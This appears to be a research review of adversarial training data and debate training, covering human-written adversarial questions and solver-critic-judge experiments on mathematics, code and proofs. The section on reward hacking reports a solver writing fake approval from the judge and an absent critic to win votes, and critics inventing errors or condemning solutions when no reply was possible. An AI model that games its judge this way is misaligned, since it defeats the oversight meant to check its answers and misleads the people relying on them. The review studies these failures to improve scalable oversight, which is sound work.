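In the main comparison, the run with a live bug-writer scored just 1.2 points higher than the run with a frozen one, but only the frozen run had reference bugs. When both runs had them, the gap was 1.6 points, or about eight bugs, which could be due to chance. The live run scored 7.0 points higher with both uses of the reference bugs than without them.

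Without the reference bugs, the live bug-writer drifted towards bugs that were difficult but unlike those in real code. Repair of realistic bugs improved early in training and later declined, especially for bugs made by people. The live bug-writer produced harder material, but that material was not always useful. The 7-point gain may also partly reflect similarity between the reference bugs and the test bugs, which came from the same four sources, though from different tasks.

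*Agon* (2026) reports a much larger benefit from competition than Kim's coding study. Two models exchange their reasoning as either partners or rivals, and the partner condition provides a control that Kim's study lacked. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 30% of 300 held-out problems after ordinary reinforcement learning, 46% after cooperative exchange and 61% after competitive exchange. The 15-point gap between cooperation and competition is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems. But each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap could be variation between runs. If further runs confirm the gap, Kim's null result reflects that study's reward and task more than competition in general.

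### Questions written to fool a model

Before language models commonly wrote their own training material, researchers paid people to write questions that a model would get wrong. That model affected only which questions people wrote, and the model later trained on them had no opponent. These studies therefore test the effect of harder material without a contest during training, which Kim's comparison could not do.

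In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) asked 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each writer to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model called ELECTRA, or to write without a model. All three groups worked from the same passages and received the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Writers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it.

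Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number for each passage. The first contained questions that people had written to fool BERT and that had succeeded. The second was a random sample of all the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they had. The third came from writers who saw no model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. NewsQA and TriviaQA are ordinary question sets, while DROP requires numerical reasoning and was written to defeat a model.

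| Training questions | Questions written to fool RoBERTa | DROP | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| Random, written against BERT | 21.3% | 38.1% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Written without a model | 12.8% | 24.4% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions but worsened it on ordinary ones. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, questions written without a model gave significantly better results than adversarial questions on nine of 12 outside data sets.

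The random questions also did better than the successful ones on three of the four tests in the table. Trying to fool a model made the data more useful for some tests, but keeping only the questions that succeeded usually made the data worse. Successful questions covered a narrower range. In samples of 1,130, for example, 148 questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Some successful questions may also have been faulty, because a model that answered correctly could look fooled if the writer's own answer was wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

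The bonus is another difference between the groups. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), an earlier project that collected adversarial examples, points out that its writers had a better incentive to do good work than writers in ordinary data collection. A gain from adversarial data might come from the pay. Higher pay doesn't easily explain the worse results on ordinary questions in the study by Kaushik and colleagues.

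A single round of data collection may also be too short. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on ten passages. Writers produced statements that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group saw no model, another faced a fixed model, and a third faced a model the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round. Experts wrote a separate test about the same passages without trying to fool a model.

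Over the first four rounds, training on the ordinary statements gave the best accuracy. By the end, training on the statements written against the updated model did, with 26% fewer errors than training on the ordinary ones. The statements written against the fixed model gave accuracy in between, and the differences from the other two groups were statistically significant. The order was the same for ALBERT, a language model that the writers had not faced. It reached 83.1% after training on the ordinary statements, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model and 85.8% with those written against the updated model. More than half of that 2.7-point gain therefore didn't require updating the model that the writers faced.

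The updated model may have helped by keeping the material varied. Writers who faced it used a wider range of words and word pairs, and their statements resembled one another less. Their statements also became more complex over the rounds, while the other groups' changed little. Writers in both adversarial groups earned a bonus for fooling the model, so the bonus can't easily explain the difference between fixed and updated opponents, but it could explain why both groups' data did better than the ordinary data. Each adversarial statement also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, although Wallace and colleagues found that a few adversarial statements were still better value than many ordinary ones.

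The long-run advantage was limited to the ten passages. On two outside tests of the same task, models trained on any of the three data sets scored about the same as the model they started from. With enough rounds, harder material written by people improved accuracy on ordinary statements about familiar passages, which Kaushik and colleagues' single round had given no reason to expect. But neither study found that this material made models generally better on new texts.

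## Critics in debate training

In Kim's legal experiment, the opponent's rebuttal could hardly affect the student's reward, which may be why competition made no difference. In debate training, a solver answers a question, a critic argues that the answer is wrong, and a judge reads both before setting the reward, so the critic's argument affects the reward directly. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for tasks where the judge can't reliably check the answers without help.

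Debate differs from ordinary training against a judge in that the judge reads a critique and the critic learns. Separating the effects of these two differences requires a training run with a critic that doesn't learn and another with no critic. Researchers have tried both, but with different methods, and their results conflict.

### The game and its rewards

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on competition mathematics. Both roles could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only the solution and a short critique. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the fraction of votes that judged its answer correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining fraction.

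The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and stayed fixed during training. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises it. The reward did not depend on the true answers, which were used only to measure the results. Kenton and colleagues would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so they care about the critic's arguments mainly for their effect on the solver.

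The baseline used the same judge without a critic. A third arm rewarded the solver for matching the true answer, which gives a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

### Reward hacking

In the baseline, the solver turned to reward hacking, winning votes by exploiting the judge's errors. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters in order to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have already typed letter 9 or may receive it later in the afternoon. After its calculation, the solver wrote several passages of fake approval from the judge and from a critic that was not present, and the judge accepted the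 answer.

By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions contained this kind of impersonation. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a similar failure in self-play against judges that have no reference answer.

Learning to convince a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems, and the baseline's results changed less. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific.

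They measured hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[ (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) ]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the solutions are correct scores 0. Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right both early and late in training.

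| Invented figures | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The reward rises by 24 points although the solver's mathematics hasn't improved, and the fall in MCC shows that the solver is hacking the judge. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it measures hacking by either player.

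### Accuracy with and without the critic

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, or 45% of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because the true-answer figure comes from one run. If another such run peaked a point higher, the percentage would fall to 37%.

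Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of the results more important than the peak. In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the solver's accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that doesn't require them to stop training at the right moment would help.

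The critic sometimes helped as intended. In one problem, the solver found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in a few sentences that it couldn't, and the judge ruled against the solver. In other cases, the critic complained about ambiguous wording or invented an objection. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

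A weaker judge benefited more from debate. The researchers removed the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Its MCC then held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, allowing the reply had not helped.

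### Learning rate, batch size and pooled runs

In debate, the solver learned more slowly because it trained at a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and on about half of each batch. Kenton and colleagues report no baseline with these settings, which is a serious gap because the settings could also have slowed the hacking. If impersonation spread at a quarter of the speed, it would take 120% of the training run to reach the level that the baseline reached at 30%.

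Slower learning probably doesn't fully explain debate's results. If debate only slowed the baseline's learning, performance should still have peaked and then declined, but it plateaued about 40% of the way through training and stayed near that level. Debate also reached a higher peak than the baseline, although a lower learning rate can sometimes improve a model's final performance too.

Failed versions of debate offer some further evidence. Without a limit on the critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. Preliminary debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than the baseline. If these runs also used the lower learning rate, slow learning was not enough to prevent failure. But Kenton and colleagues don't give the settings for these runs, and a critic that hacks the judge causes a different problem from a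 solver that hacks it. The best control would be a baseline with a quarter of the learning rate and half the batch size, trained long enough to show whether its accuracy eventually falls.

The limits of 50, 100 or 150 words applied only to critiques and replies, so they can't explain the gain by themselves, but the gain depended on them. The researchers had to adjust the game before it worked, so debate may have received more tuning than the baseline. They did try two other ways to make judging without a critic more reliable. Showing the judge two solutions at once led to faster hacking, and requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy.

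The reported 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak is too high. The calculation assumes that several attempts at the same problem are independent, though they tend to succeed or fail together, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The pooled debate runs also combine three word limits and a different critic prompt, while the baseline runs differ only in their random seeds. This matters less because the individual debate runs had similar peaks and varied about as much as the baseline runs.

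The way they chose the peaks may also favour debate. For each run, they used the same true answers to find the best stretch of training and to estimate peak accuracy, so chance inflates the estimate. A curve that stays near its peak has more stretches that could score highest by luck than one that soon falls, so some of the 2.1 points may come from the plateau's length. Choosing the peak on one half of the held-out problems and measuring it on the other half would avoid this bias.

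### A critic that doesn't learn

All these comparisons change both the judge's information and the critic's training. The preliminary runs with frozen critics could have separated the two effects. Those runs had poor results, so Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn as well. But they report no scores and do not name the frozen models, which may have been poor critics from the start.

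Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2026. In their experiments, adding a critic generally made the solver more accurate, but optimising the critic made no detectable difference. They used best-of-N selection to imitate training with less compute, and did not train any models. Best-of-N selection generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

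Their nested procedure starts with a pool of solutions to one problem and a pool of critiques for each solution. The judge scores each pair of solution and critique by estimating the probability that the solution is correct. The procedure first simulates a critic that draws m critiques at random and uses the one that lowers the score most. The expected score under this critic becomes the solution's value. The procedure then simulates a solver that draws n solutions at random and submits the one with the highest value. The critic is unoptimised when m = 1, as is the solver when n = 1.

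Because draws are with replacement, the chance of selecting a solution has a simple formula. If a pool contains N solutions and a solution ranks r-th from the bottom, its chance is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks higher, and the second is the chance that all of them rank lower.

Suppose there are two solutions, one wrong and one correct, and n = 2, so the higher-scoring one has a 75% chance of selection. Without a critique, the judge gives the wrong solution 0.8 and the correct one 0.7. Each solution has two critiques, which lower the wrong solution's score to 0.7 or 0.1 and the correct one's to 0.6 or 0.5.

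| Critic | Value of the wrong solution | Value of the correct solution | Chance of selecting the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Unoptimised, m = 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 75% |
| Optimised, m = 2 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 75% |

Choosing between solutions at random gives 50% accuracy. Selecting without a critic lowers accuracy to 25%, while adding an unoptimised critic raises it to 75%. Optimising the critic lowers the wrong solution's value further but doesn't change the solutions' ranking, so accuracy stays at 75%.

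Optimising the critic would matter if most critiques missed the error. Suppose the wrong solution's two scores were 0.9 and 0.3 instead. Its value would be 0.60 with the unoptimised critic, above the correct solution's 0.55. With the optimised critic, its value would fall to 0.45, below the correct solution's 0.525. Accuracy would then rise from 25% to 75%.

### Results on code, puzzles and proofs

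The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic, and the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as judge. They covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F-Lean (mathematical proofs that the program Lean can check). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet could solve only some of the time. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique, at a cost of about $500.

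Without a critic, stronger selection lowered accuracy on the programming problems while the judge's scores rose, a pattern of reward hacking. On the grid puzzles, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Letting the solver reply helped on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Results were broadly similar with other solvers and judges, and on 30 questions drawn at random from those Sonnet could sometimes solve.

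A debate also produces much more text than a solution alone, and models often do better when they can write more before answering. The Arcadia Alignment researchers therefore ran a token-matched control, in which the solver had no critic but had a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and reply together. Accuracy rose in all three areas. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, so extra thinking doesn't fully explain debate's gain there. On the Lean proofs, extra thinking did better than debate.

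The control matches the amount of text in one debate but not the computation used by the whole procedure, which scores each solution against many critiques. The control also gives the extra text to the solver, while a critique gives it to the judge. A separate test on LiveCodeBench let the judge reason before voting. This raised accuracy when there was no critic but hardly changed the other results, so a critique from a stronger model seems to give the judge something its own reasoning doesn't.

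The Arcadia Alignment researchers describe their evidence on critic optimisation as inconclusive, not as proof that optimisation has no effect. On five of ten programming problems, optimising the critic raised accuracy because the selected critiques more often contained a working counterexample, an input for which the program gives the wrong result. On another problem, even the strongest critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimisation lowered accuracy. These effects largely cancelled out in the average. The estimates also become noisier as selection gets stronger, because they rely on fewer critiques from the pool.

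A follow-up analysis, in a comment on their article, found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench when the solver could reply. The unoptimised critic is therefore a stronger control than its name suggests, because averaging gives each solution a more reliable score than a single critique would.

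### When the critic hacks the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, the solver became more accurate with a trained critic than without one, though less accurate than with true answers as the reward. With a stronger judge, the methods did about equally well. These comparisons used only one random seed.

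The critic in that experiment learned to attack every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emphatic language. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed with the solver and then condemned the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, yet the solver kept improving.

A poor judge can still provide a useful reward. Suppose it accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour correct answers. This counts as reward hacking by the MCC measure, even though the solver's answers are improving.

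In a test that supports the same conclusion, Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The solver soon ignored the instruction because correct answers won more easily, but the critic kept inventing errors. Peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, though the judge's verdicts were less reliable. An honest critic therefore isn't always necessary to improve the solver.

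It is less clear why the judge's reliability fell in one experiment and held up in the other. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which left it less to learn, and that the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The length of the critiques may also matter. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as the DeepMind critic, which was limited to 150 words, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no word limit.

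### Debate and one-sided persuasion

An earlier experiment also found a benefit from training debaters, but measured it by the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about short stories. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model debated each question, one assigned the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted from it.

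Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four points, even though no one told the debaters which answer was correct. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained "consultants", which argue for one assigned answer without an opponent. This training made the consultants more persuasive but did not improve the judge's accuracy. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much text as before, while the consultants appeared to quote less and mostly repeated themselves.

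Averages over all stages of training show how much of debate's advantage depends on the two sides answering each other.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who defends the right answer half the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, in separate judgements | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points come from judges hearing both sides, without either side seeing the other's argument. The other two may not come from rebuttal either, because the debaters and consultants were trained differently. Judges were also as accurate after one round of debate as after two, although neither side had seen the other's case in the first round.

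These results support training debaters, but they don't isolate the effect of training an opponent. Both sides improved together, so the judge may have become more accurate because the side with the right answer learned to quote better evidence. Training one debater against a frozen copy would separate these effects. The outcome measured also differs from that of the later experiments, because a debater with an assigned answer can make the judge more accurate but can't become better at choosing the answer.

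### Why frozen critics may have failed in one study and helped in another

Different amounts of optimisation are one likely reason for the conflict. Best-of-N selection can only choose among answers the solver already gives, one problem at a time. Reinforcement learning can make the solver use a once-rare trick on every problem, as the spread of impersonation in the DeepMind baseline shows. A judge with a frozen critic is a fixed scoring system, and Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation to find flaws in any such system. A frozen critic could therefore be good enough for choosing among 20 answers but fail over a long training run. The Arcadia Alignment researchers suggest that optimising the critic may help only once the solver has learned to exploit the fixed one.

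The frozen critics may also have differed in how much they could tell the judge. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested untrained critics that could agree or disagree with a solution. On programming problems, a 35-billion-parameter judge scored 0.83 with a 122-billion-parameter Qwen critic, compared with 0.69 when the solver explained its own answer at length. The scale gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. When the 35-billion-parameter model was the critic for a 4-billion-parameter judge, it brought no gain.

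Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, the critic was probably much stronger than the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, the model that became the critic was at first slightly worse than the judge at solving the problems. A critic frozen at that level might have had little to add, while a trained one could improve along with the solver.

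The critic's instructions could also matter. The Arcadia Alignment prompts forbade the critic to concede, so it attacked every solution from the start. One of DeepMind's prompts told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and that critic often conceded early in training. It stopped doing so as training continued, but a frozen critic with the same prompt would not have stopped. Each solution in the DeepMind runs also received only one critique, so its reward was noisier than an average over 50 critiques.

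Reinforcement learning runs with matched settings could distinguish between these explanations. Every run would need the same learning rate and number of training examples, whether the solver faced no critic, a frozen critic or a live one. The frozen critic should be skilled. Kenton and colleagues paired solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training and found no clear improvement in the critic after about a quarter of the run. They could freeze the critic at that point and train a new solver against it from the beginning. If the new solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak, a skilled critic would be enough. If it rose and then fell while a solver with a live critic remained stable, the critic would need to keep adapting.
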